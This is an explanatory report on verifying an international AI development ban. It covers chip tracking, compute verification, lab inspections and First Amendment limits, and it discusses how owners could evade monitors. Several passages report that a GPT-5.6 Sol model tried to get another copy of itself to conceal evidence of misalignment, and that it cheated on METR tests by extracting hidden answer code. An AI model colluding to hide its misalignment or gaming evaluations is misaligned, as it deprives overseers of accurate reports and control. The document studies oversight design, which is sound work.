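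American policy on legal sales has also changed repeatedly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. A month later, a House committee voted 42 to 2 to require export licences for advanced chips, over the objections of the White House's AI adviser, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. In November, Commerce issued a rule against a different loophole, in which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. Location checks can't detect this practice because the chips never move.

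Congress may soon require chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require exporters to protect advanced chips with some means of detecting diversion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Senate has separately approved rewards for people who report chip smuggling, worth 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines.

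The Chip Security Act lets the department choose the method, which could be signal delay, company statements or inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's March 2026 text calls only for "periodic" inspections, which an owner may be able to predict. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the point, because people who can predict an inspection can have dummy servers ready for it.

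The act has a larger gap as a tool for enforcing a ban on superintelligence, because it covers only chips sent abroad. A company in Texas could own a million chips without appearing in any register. That makes sense for a law against smuggling to China, but under a treaty, China would want to know about chips in the United States at least as much as the United States wants to know about China's.

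### Objections to tracked chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are for government audits.

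After that announcement, it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call it untested, since nobody has shown that the software works against an owner determined to defeat it. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a capable government, and they treat software tracking as a supplement useful mainly against private violators. The system also depends on Nvidia, which earns money from the customers it would be checking. A verification body would want its own landmark servers and copy of the records.

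China objects that a chip that reports to an American company might have other functions too. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Measuring delay does not require a back door, because the chip only has to sign a random number. Outside engineers could examine the software that signs it. Under a treaty, China could also run landmark servers, and the same rules would apply to Huawei's chips.

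China would still have reason to be suspicious, because MIRI's draft also lists remote deactivation among the methods that inspectors might use. The Executive Council would control the off switch and could act only with China's consent, but anyone who stole the codes could use the switch too. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping location checks separate from any means of turning chips off.

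Both militaries could also object that a register of data centres would serve as a list of targets. The draft accepts this and even counts it as an advantage, because governments could more easily disable the chips of a country that broke the agreement. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under the START treaty of 1991, in an annex that they kept from the public.

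## How could inspectors tell what the chips are doing?

A chip register can show that a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The owner therefore has to report what the chips do, and inspectors have to check that the report is correct (the chips did the work listed) and complete (they did no other sizeable work). A truthful list of a hundred harmless jobs is nearly useless if it leaves out one large training run.

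In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, base a verification plan on this distinction. They consider only large projects, which occupy thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would also have to check that the reported work was legal and that the owner had no unregistered data centres. The plan would be about as strong as its weakest check, because anyone cheating would look for the check they were most likely to evade.

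Inspectors can start checking whether an owner has reported every job by comparing the chip-hours reported with the chip-hours available. Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in June, and reports jobs that add up to 6.8 million. At half the chips' top speed, the missing 400,000 chip-hours are enough for about 7×10^23 FLOP, some seventy times the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty requires permission. The chips may have been idle, which electricity meters could help to confirm. But chip-hours are a rough measure of computation. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may achieve anything from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software.

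### Repeating part of the work

The most direct way to check a reported training run is to do some of it again. It would cost too much to repeat all of it, so inspectors would repeat a random sample:

1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights, as most developers do anyway for backup.
2. He gives the inspectors a hash of each snapshot and of the code and training data. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file.
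3. After the run, the inspectors pick some pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random.
4. The developer supplies the earlier snapshot of each pair, together with the code and data he used before saving the next one.
5. A computer that both sides trust repeats this stretch of training and compares the result with the later snapshot.

The hashes keep the files secret but prevent the developer from rewriting them once he knows which parts the inspectors want to see. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version, in which the developer combines the hashes of all the records into a tree and signs the single hash at the top. He can later reveal one record and prove that it was in the tree from the start.

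If a share f of the stretches is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is:

- 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the stretches are false and inspectors check 60, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for a sample of registered chips, but it needs more assumptions here. Inspectors must choose the stretches unpredictably, and only after they have received the hashes. The stretches should all contain about the same amount of computation, and the comparison must expose every false stretch it is applied to. If it exposes only half of them, the chance falls to 78 percent.

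Sixty checks would not be enough for a strict ban. The Malaysian data centre could perform about 1.6×10^26 FLOP in a year, and a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.6 percent of that. Inspectors would need about 470 checks a year to have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one false report about that run. In a data centre ten times as large, they would need about 4,700.

Repeating the reported training can show that it produces the reported model, but not that these particular chips ran it. To connect the training to the chips, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using each chip's firmware, its built-in control software. The firmware would pause the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days, and store a hash of the part of the model then in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner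 would have to produce a training record that leads to each stored hash.

Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 2.56×10^24 FLOP among 100,000 H100s within a month of its end. For a limit of 10^24, the same formula gives about 7,600. Both figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Shavit also estimates that about 230 inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. MIRI's lower ceiling would take about ten times as many inspectors.

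A developer might also invent a training record that passes the comparison. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents two further tests. The first requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it can't choose convenient ones afterwards. The second uses the fact that AI models briefly fit the examples they have just seen unusually well, so a genuine snapshot should show this effect for the data the developer claims to have used just before it. In experiments, the paper's methods caught a wide variety of false records, including every kind known from earlier research.

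Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but point out that there have been few experiments and that someone may find a new kind of false record. Fixing a random order for the data beforehand also doesn't work when a model produces its own data during training, as many recent models do.

Exact repetition is also hard, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. An honest repetition may therefore not match perfectly, and inspectors must decide how much difference to tolerate. This problem is shrinking for inference, where inspectors would repeat a sample of answers instead of stretches of training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) states that inference can already give identical answers when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. In April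 2026, DeepSeek published software designed to produce identical answers in a large commercial model with little loss of speed.

The trusted computer may be the greatest obstacle. The developer fears that the computer will leak its model, and the inspectors fear that the developer has tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and run the computer while the developer controls everything that leaves the building. The inspectors might then learn only whether the results matched. But they may need the same type of chip as the developer, perhaps from a manufacturer they don't trust. They could avoid needing that chip by imitating it in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing.

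### Telling training from inference

Inspectors could check whether a data centre that has permission only to run finished models is training new ones, because the two activities leave different physical traces. Large training runs draw a high, steady amount of power for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange data with one another. When a data centre runs finished models (inference), its power use depends more on customer demand, which changes with the time of day.

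Software can learn to recognise these patterns from power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the processors are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a test in which such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the owners in such tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well the method works against owners who are. Spreading the work over several providers also makes the method less accurate.

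Even with 95 percent accuracy, most alarms can be false if violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are forbidden training and the software misclassifies 5 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would catch 95 of the forbidden jobs but also raise 495 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be false. This is acceptable if an alarm leads to a question or a repeated calculation, but not if it leads to sanctions.

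Electricity meters alone give even cruder evidence. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and a climate simulation might draw the same amount. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training. The advantages of power readings are that they reveal almost nothing about an owner's code and that most large sites already record them.

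Pattern recognition also can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the method would probably be hard to make reliable against a government. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could watch known jobs and learn what each looks like on that owner's machines.

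### Recording everything that goes in and out

The owner of a data centre could run a secret job, but the result would be of limited use if it never left the building. In a June 2026 paper, Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose recording all data that enters or leaves the data centre.

The paper proposes a secure gateway on every connection between the chips and the outside world. The gateway would calculate hashes of all the data passing through and send only these to the inspectors, while the owner stored the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a secure verification centre, which would repeat the computation behind it. A hash the owner could not explain would mean that undeclared data had entered or left. Using the same formula as above, the paper shows that if 0.1 percent of the records were falsely reported,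 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting it.

The design's most original feature is that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, give each side its own copy of the signals. The owner can check that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can check that nobody has altered those hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can determine the outcome. The gateway also replaces technical labels on the messages and evens out their timing, because either could carry hidden information.

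Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Even with very wasteful formatting, the owner would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. The inspectors' hashes would take up at most another 200 petabytes.

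Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. This gap is probably manageable, because engineers have already built similar devices that clean network traffic at the higher speed.

A more serious problem is that a model's answers naturally vary a little, so messages can be hidden in the variation. For a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, the paper estimates that in the worst case about 40 megabits a second could leak this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Most of this leakage would be prevented if verification centres could repeat every answer exactly. But the discovery that one training method works better than another can be sent as a single yes or no, and Cankaya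 and colleagues accept that they can't block very small leaks. The design also assumes that data has no other way out, so guards and cameras would still have to watch the building.

Inspectors could also record the traffic inside a data centre, which would reveal much more about the work itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single recording point could fill a one-terabyte drive in between 0.1 and 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to keep only samples. No one yet knows how to reconstruct a program reliably from such samples. Manufacturers would also have to redesign some of their most advanced equipment before inspectors could tap the fastest links, which run between individual chips.

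### Slowing the connections

Inspectors could make some activities impractical instead of finding out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips in each group would have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to anything outside the group.

This works because chips send far less data when they output text than when they train a model together. If each chip in a group produces 2,000 tokens a second in the wasteful format above, the group sends out about 50 megabytes a second. If several groups tried to train one model with 100 billion weights using ordinary methods, they might have to exchange about 200 gigabytes after each training step. At 50 megabytes a second, one exchange would take more than an hour, and a run with 100,000 steps would take over twelve years.

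Scher and Thiergart consider this method especially promising. Inspectors would have to visit the site and monitor the cables, but they would not need to see any code. The method's main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that is low enough today may be too high in a few years.

The groups must also be small enough for the compute limit being enforced. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about five years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the American pause begins, but only six months to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. Slow connections between groups would therefore help enforce a high limit much more than a low one. They would not stop small experiments within a group.

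### Checks built into the chips

Chips could provide evidence of which programs they run. Several manufacturers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced chips with secure enclaves, protected areas in which data stays encrypted and only approved programs can run. The chip can sign a certificate identifying the program it ran. With enough of these certificates, an owner could show which code and data produced a model without handing over the code, data or model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried using the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

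Protecting a customer's data from a thief is much easier than protecting a treaty from a government that owns the chips and may control their manufacturer. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips would withstand attacks by such a government. They cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent, and replacing four million chips would cost about $120 billion.

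On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs. According to Ansari, H100s already contain such counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. One proposal would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across each chip, using less than 1 percent of its area. Another would put a separate guard processor next to the chip in a sealed enclosure to check everything that enters or leaves. The enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but a single flaw in the guard processor could defeat the whole system.

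A meter could help enforce expiring licences like those in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan. The chip receives an allowance of operations, like prepaid phone credit, and slows down or stops when that runs out, unless it gets a new signed licence. Inspectors could withhold the licence until the owner had accounted for the previous month. This would gradually make a hidden data centre useless, which no other method in this section can do.

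Licences raise the same political problem as remote deactivation. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences and inspectors watch those chips. The inspectors would know about every licence but could not refuse one. The United States and China may find this easier to accept, but it removes most of the power to enforce the rules.

Ansari argues that governments should require only that tampering with chips leave visible traces, not that it be impossible. Inspectors would regularly examine a random sample of chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its seals and cameras. This standard is more realistic, but it means that on-chip checks can't fully replace visits.

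### Switching the chips off

The last resort is to cut the power. Baker and colleagues include temporary shutdowns among the steps governments could take when they find ambiguous signs of a violation.

Verifying that a data centre is off requires no new technology. Inspectors would disconnect the power supply, seal the switches, install cameras, and look for unmetered cables and backup generators. Ten thousand H100s at full power use about seven megawatts for the chips alone, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Meters and infrared cameras would quickly show if a large part of the site had started up again, without revealing anything about the owner's code or models.

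A shutdown stops the permitted work too, so the Malaysian owner's customers would lose their services, perhaps because of a false alarm. A government could also easily reverse the shutdown by breaking the seals.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods on a scale from usable now to speculative and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. The table combines these ratings with estimates from Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya and colleagues. The entries for switching off are based on the equipment it needs.

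| Method | How mature | Time needed | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating work | Research experiments; trusted computers still to be built | Probably years | Whether results match, if the trusted computer is secure |
| Recognising patterns | Usable with cooperative owners; unproven against others | Available now in simple form | Power and traffic, but no code |
| Recording data at the boundary | Design and software simulation | Months for a demonstration; no timetable for installation | Hashes and the results of later checks |
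| Slow connections | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Not estimated, but probably short | Layout of the cables, but no code |
| Guard processor in a sealed enclosure | No working prototype | Under two years to design and test, then installation on existing chips | Little, if the processor is secure |
| Metering and licences inside the chip | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to become widespread | Amount of computation |
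| Switching off | Existing equipment | Available now | That the chips are off |

If manufacturers started work on built-in meters at the beginning of 2027, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate for the guard processor is shorter, mainly because it could be attached to chips already in use. But Scher and Thiergart made that estimate in November 2024, and Ansari still knew of no working prototype of either device in April 2026. Lack of money may be one reason. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for guard processors in 2024, enough to buy about 130 H100s.

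Governments could start sooner if they accepted less secrecy. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code and walk through the building doesn't need an encrypted certificate. MIRI's draft takes this approach for medium-sized runs, but it would reveal trade secrets to foreign officials, which the methods in the table are largely meant to avoid.

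### Six layers

Since none of these methods is reliable enough alone, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record network traffic
- sensors that measure power and similar quantities, combined with repeated calculations
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

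Each layer is meant to cover the whole task, from checking reports to finding hidden data centres, so that if one fails, the others can still catch a violation. The scheme uses pattern recognition only as a supplement, because it is too coarse to complete any part of the task.

In the Malaysian example, power sensors might show that the chips were busy during the 400,000 missing hours, and the network record might show an unusually large file leaving the building on 30 June. Inspectors would demand the file, repeat part of the computation that produced it, and ask the engineers on duty what they had been running. To deceive them, the owner would need a false explanation consistent with the power readings, the hashes and several engineers' accounts.

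Two fully independent layers that each had a 70 percent chance of detecting a violation would together have a 91 percent chance. In practice they would not be fully independent. For example, a government that controls the chip manufacturer may also strongly influence the staff. But the layers can reinforce each other, because tampering with chips or sensors takes people, and each of them might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, not including the people who built or maintained the data centres. The three layers that depend on people need little new technology and could start first, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

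All six layers work best against large projects. The hypothetical company that tests a new training method on eight H100s for a week would use less than 0.02 percent of the Malaysian data centre's capacity in June. If the owner disguised the experiment as ordinary work, inspectors would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it with 60 random checks, and would need about 16,000 checks for a 95 percent chance.

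## How could research be inspected inside a known laboratory?

An experiment that occupies eight chips for a week is easy to hide among a data centre's ordinary work, but harder to hide from someone inside the laboratory, because the people running it usually write a plan, change some code, keep notes and talk to colleagues. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors visit AI developers to review code and interview key staff. They also list ways to evade these visits, such as hiding the code or finishing the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Inspectors may be able to find code hidden in a laboratory they visit, but they can do little about an organisation they don't know exists.

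### A catalogue of 28 methods

Scher's June 2026 paper has the most detailed list of methods, with 28. Eight are for finding covert projects, and twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves. Five are for checking what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

Scher considered a larger set and left out the least promising. He ranked the rest by priority within each group, informally weighing drawbacks, such as lost privacy and years of development, against how well each method would work on likely violators. He gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much better the first method in a group is than the second. He also acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is teaching researchers the rules, which produces no evidence but makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

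Organisations would have to declare themselves if they were among the most likely to do restricted research, either because they have the skills or because their lawful work resembles it. These would include OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two of the twelve methods for these organisations matter only if the agreement also restricts chip design, as MIRI's draft does. Chip designers rely on software from a few companies, such as Synopsys and Cadence, which could refuse to serve forbidden projects. The manufacturers can also see much of a chip's design, and outside engineers could take finished chips apart to check whether the chips had improved.

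### One laboratory, one quarter

Suppose a company called Larkfield used to build frontier models. Under a treaty like MIRI's, its 300 researchers and engineers run the old models for customers and train new medical models with permission. In February, an engineer studying why one of these models gives overconfident answers discovers that reordering its training examples halves the compute needed to train it. The rules require her to stop and report this. Instead, she tells two colleagues, and the three secretly spend a month improving the method.

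The table lists nine methods from the catalogue, roughly in the order in which Larkfield would encounter them.

| Method | What inspectors see | What it is most likely to catch | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of research plans | Aims and methods before work starts | Honest mistakes | Review of clinical trials |
| Resident auditors | Daily work, and the people doing it | Permitted work that gradually becomes forbidden | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
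| Record-keeping | Notes, code and computing logs on request | Gaps and contradictions | Facility records under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Monitoring of work devices | Activity on staff computers | Careless concealment | Companies' software against data theft |
| AI-assisted code review | Alarms about suspicious code | Forbidden experiments in the company's own code | Automated checks for bugs and security flaws |
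| Screening of AI use | Alarms about requests and answers | Use of AI models for forbidden research | AI companies' filters against misuse |
| Review of training code | The methods used in a training run | New methods applied on a large scale | None that Scher cites |
| Review before publication | Draft papers | Accidental disclosure | Nuclear secrecy law |
| Signed attestations | Statements by several employees | Managers who prefer not to know | Sarbanes–Oxley certification |

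In January, Larkfield registers its research plans. American regulators already review plans for clinical trials, and ethics boards do the same for research on human subjects. Larkfield's study of overconfidence is legal and its description is accurate, so the reviewers approve it. They can't stop the later violation, because nobody has planned it yet. But once the three engineers leave the registered plan, they can't easily claim that they thought the work was allowed. Scher notes that existing reviews are slow and thinks automation could make them much faster. Speed would matter a lot to Larkfield because AI researchers change their plans all the time, and if each change took a month to approve, they would soon write vague plans.

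Larkfield also has four resident auditors, two from the United States and two from China. Unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept voluntarily, these auditors work for the verification body, so Larkfield can't dismiss them. They attend meetings, read experiment logs and have lunch with the staff. They might notice that three engineers have stopped talking about their work, but each auditor has to keep track of 75 people.

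Auditors who spend years in one place may become too friendly with the people they inspect. To guard against this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires resident inspectors to disclose existing relationships with plant staff, discourages them from joining social activities with employees, and limits them to seven years at one plant, according to its 2022 background note. The NRC has extended this limit to ten years for inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities. Auditors of AI laboratories would need stricter rules on past employment, because so many qualified people have worked for the companies involved.

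The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that changes adopted in March 2026, together with other savings, will cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, but each nuclear plant will keep its two resident inspectors. The commission justified the cut by citing 25 years of safe operation under its current system. An AI laboratory would have no such record at first, and even a good record would be less reassuring, because a single leaked training method can spread around the world.

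The auditors can also ask for Larkfield's records, such as meeting notes, code changes and computing logs. Scher considers record-keeping easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence, because the staff decide what to write down. A signed ledger of the company's code would help by making its history hard to rewrite later. The engineers' project might then show up as a period when the chips were in use but nobody had recorded why.

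Monitoring software on work computers might show that an engineer had copied a folder of results to a private drive. Many companies already use such software to prevent data theft, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new. The software also can't detect discussions of the project on the engineers' own phones. Scher therefore lists secure rooms without personal devices, like those where officials read secret documents. He ranks them last among the twelve methods, which seems right for a company that mostly makes medical software.

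### A thousand false alarms

In February, the three engineers start changing Larkfield's code. An AI reviewer reads every change, along with experiment logs and research documents, and tells the inspectors only about possible violations. Scher ranks this first among the methods for declared organisations, partly because it could protect the company's privacy.

Suppose the staff make 100,000 code changes during the quarter, or about five per person per working day, and ten of them are violations. The reviewer catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless changes:

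- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms
- 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes an hour to check, the work would occupy two inspectors for the whole quarter, which a treaty organisation could afford. Boredom is the greater danger, because an inspector could easily check a hundred alarms in a row without finding anything and might not look closely at the next one.

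A second AI reviewer with the same error rates could check the first one's alarms. If the two made their mistakes independently, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But two copies of the same model would probably misunderstand the same code, so the second reviewer should at least be a different model.

Inspectors also benefit because violations tend to come in groups. If all ten changes belong to the engineers' secret project, inspectors need to recognise only one to start asking questions. The engineers know this and would try to disguise all ten in the same way, perhaps as an ordinary data-loading fix.

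Scher identifies two further difficulties. Outsiders must be sure that the reviewer sees all the code, and the reviewer must be competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection. There is some evidence that sabotage is possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, reports that OpenAI told it of incidents in which the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions).

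### Checking what the AI does

The engineers might ask one of Larkfield's old models to design their experiments. Another AI system could screen the model's work by checking users' requests, the tools the model uses and its answers. AI companies already screen for prohibited uses such as help with biological weapons, and Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every chip would be much harder.

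Users can also disguise their requests. An engineer might present the problem of ordering training examples as a warehouse scheduling problem, and the model could give her a useful answer without any mention of AI. Inspectors could instead allow chips to run only approved models that are bad at AI research. This would require a reliable way to show that a model is bad at AI research, and a way to stop chip owners from running other models. The nearest precedent for stopping them is software meant to prevent people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor track record.

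In March, the engineers want to try their method on Larkfield's next medical model. The run is large enough to need permission, so inspectors compare its code with the list of approved techniques, as in MIRI's draft. An unfamiliar rule for ordering the training examples should stand out, so the three engineers are most likely to be caught here. They could avoid the review by never using a large cluster, but then they would not learn whether their method works at scale.

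They would have a better chance if they had improved the training data instead. Inspectors would first need to confirm which data Larkfield had used, and the methods for doing this need more research. They would then need a definition of a forbidden improvement. Scher suggests limiting the share of AI-generated text or the subjects that the data covers. Such a limit might stop a developer from using a strong model to write a million programming exercises, but not from replacing bad textbooks with good ones.

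Larkfield also has to submit its paper on overconfidence before publishing it. The paper doesn't mention the faster method, so the reviewers approve it. This check works mainly on honest researchers who don't realise that their results are restricted. The check would also have to happen earlier than scientists are used to, because many share their code publicly while they are still working on it.

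On 31 March, five employees from different divisions are asked to sign a statement that Larkfield has no restricted research under way or planned. This is modelled on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the heads of American companies to certify their financial reports personally and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Four of the five know nothing and sign honestly. The fifth manages the three engineers and has heard rumours, so she has a strong reason to question the engineers before she signs. Scher considers attestations cheap but useless against a highly competent adversary, and they would achieve nothing if Larkfield's management were running the secret project.

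### Testing for unexplained gains

Inspectors could also test Larkfield's models. If an agreement has stopped research and capped compute, a new model trained with the same compute as last year's should be about as capable. If it is much better, somebody may have used a forbidden method or more chips than they reported. Scher thinks this would be most useful where inspectors can see little of the development process, for example because governments have refused to let them into laboratories.

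The inspectors would need to know how capable to expect the model to be. AI researchers can't predict this reliably from the compute and data used in training, so a surprising result may have an innocent explanation. The inspectors would also need to measure the model's capabilities accurately, and METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how difficult that can be.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The result therefore depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating:

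| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is roughly equal to the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If Opus 4.6 were the most capable model a treaty allowed, inspectors using the first method would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was no better, while those using the third would find a 24-fold improvement.

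METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of rival models, based on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Inspectors enforcing a ban could not rely on the trend, because they would be trying to find out whether it had stopped. They could use a surprising score as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a violation.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model behaved much better, it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that tests before release can't settle whether it had, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. This is a good argument for resident auditors, who could see how a model had behaved during months of internal use.

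### Free speech

Most of these methods would restrict researchers' actions, but some would also restrict their speech, which the First Amendment protects in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might respond to this constitutional problem. Scher also wrote the catalogue, and both authors support restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

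They conclude that a government order to keep AI research secret would probably be a classic prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do so in 1971, when the Supreme Court let the New York Times publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

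Earlier laws provide some support for secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions. Scher and colleagues note that agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for patents on cryptography.

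Courts have rarely tested such laws. In 1979, a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the judge's order. Mark and Scher point out that the government could at least show what a hydrogen bomb does. They find no clear precedent for censoring research because of a speculative danger, even if the danger is human extinction. Since they wrote, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, which makes the danger less speculative. But a lawyer would struggle to use that break-in to argue that publishing one training method would cause immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

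Rulings on computer code are more mixed. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein objected to needing a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court agreed in 1996 that the program was speech, although the ruling doesn't bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the version of a program that people read, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld limits on publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Mark and Scher observe that courts have often accepted rules aimed at what software does rather than at the ideas it expresses.

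They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers discuss with each other, but probably not a model's weights, which only a machine can use. A government could therefore stop Larkfield from releasing a model more easily than it could stop the engineer from explaining how she trained it. This is a problem for a ban on research, because her explanation could spread the method more than the model's release would.

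A licensing system would have a better chance in court than an outright ban on publication. Mark and Scher write that judges usually require such a system to have clear standards, quick decisions, a right of appeal to a court, and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. Registering research plans could meet these conditions. The right of appeal would be awkward under a treaty, because an American judge can't overrule an international body. The domestic agency that MIRI's draft requires in each country would therefore probably have to make the decisions that affect that country's researchers.

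Even a lawful ban on publication would be hard to enforce. To convict the engineer of revealing a secret method, prosecutors might have to describe the method in open court. For this reason, according to Mark and Scher, officials often handle leaks of classified information through internal discipline. But an agency can discipline only its own staff, and the engineer works for a private company.

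### Academic freedom

Bernstein wrote his program as an academic project, and Mark and Scher think courts would protect university research more strongly than company research. A professor with eight chips could therefore have more legal freedom than Larkfield to publish a better training method, even though the method would be just as useful to anyone building a superintelligence.

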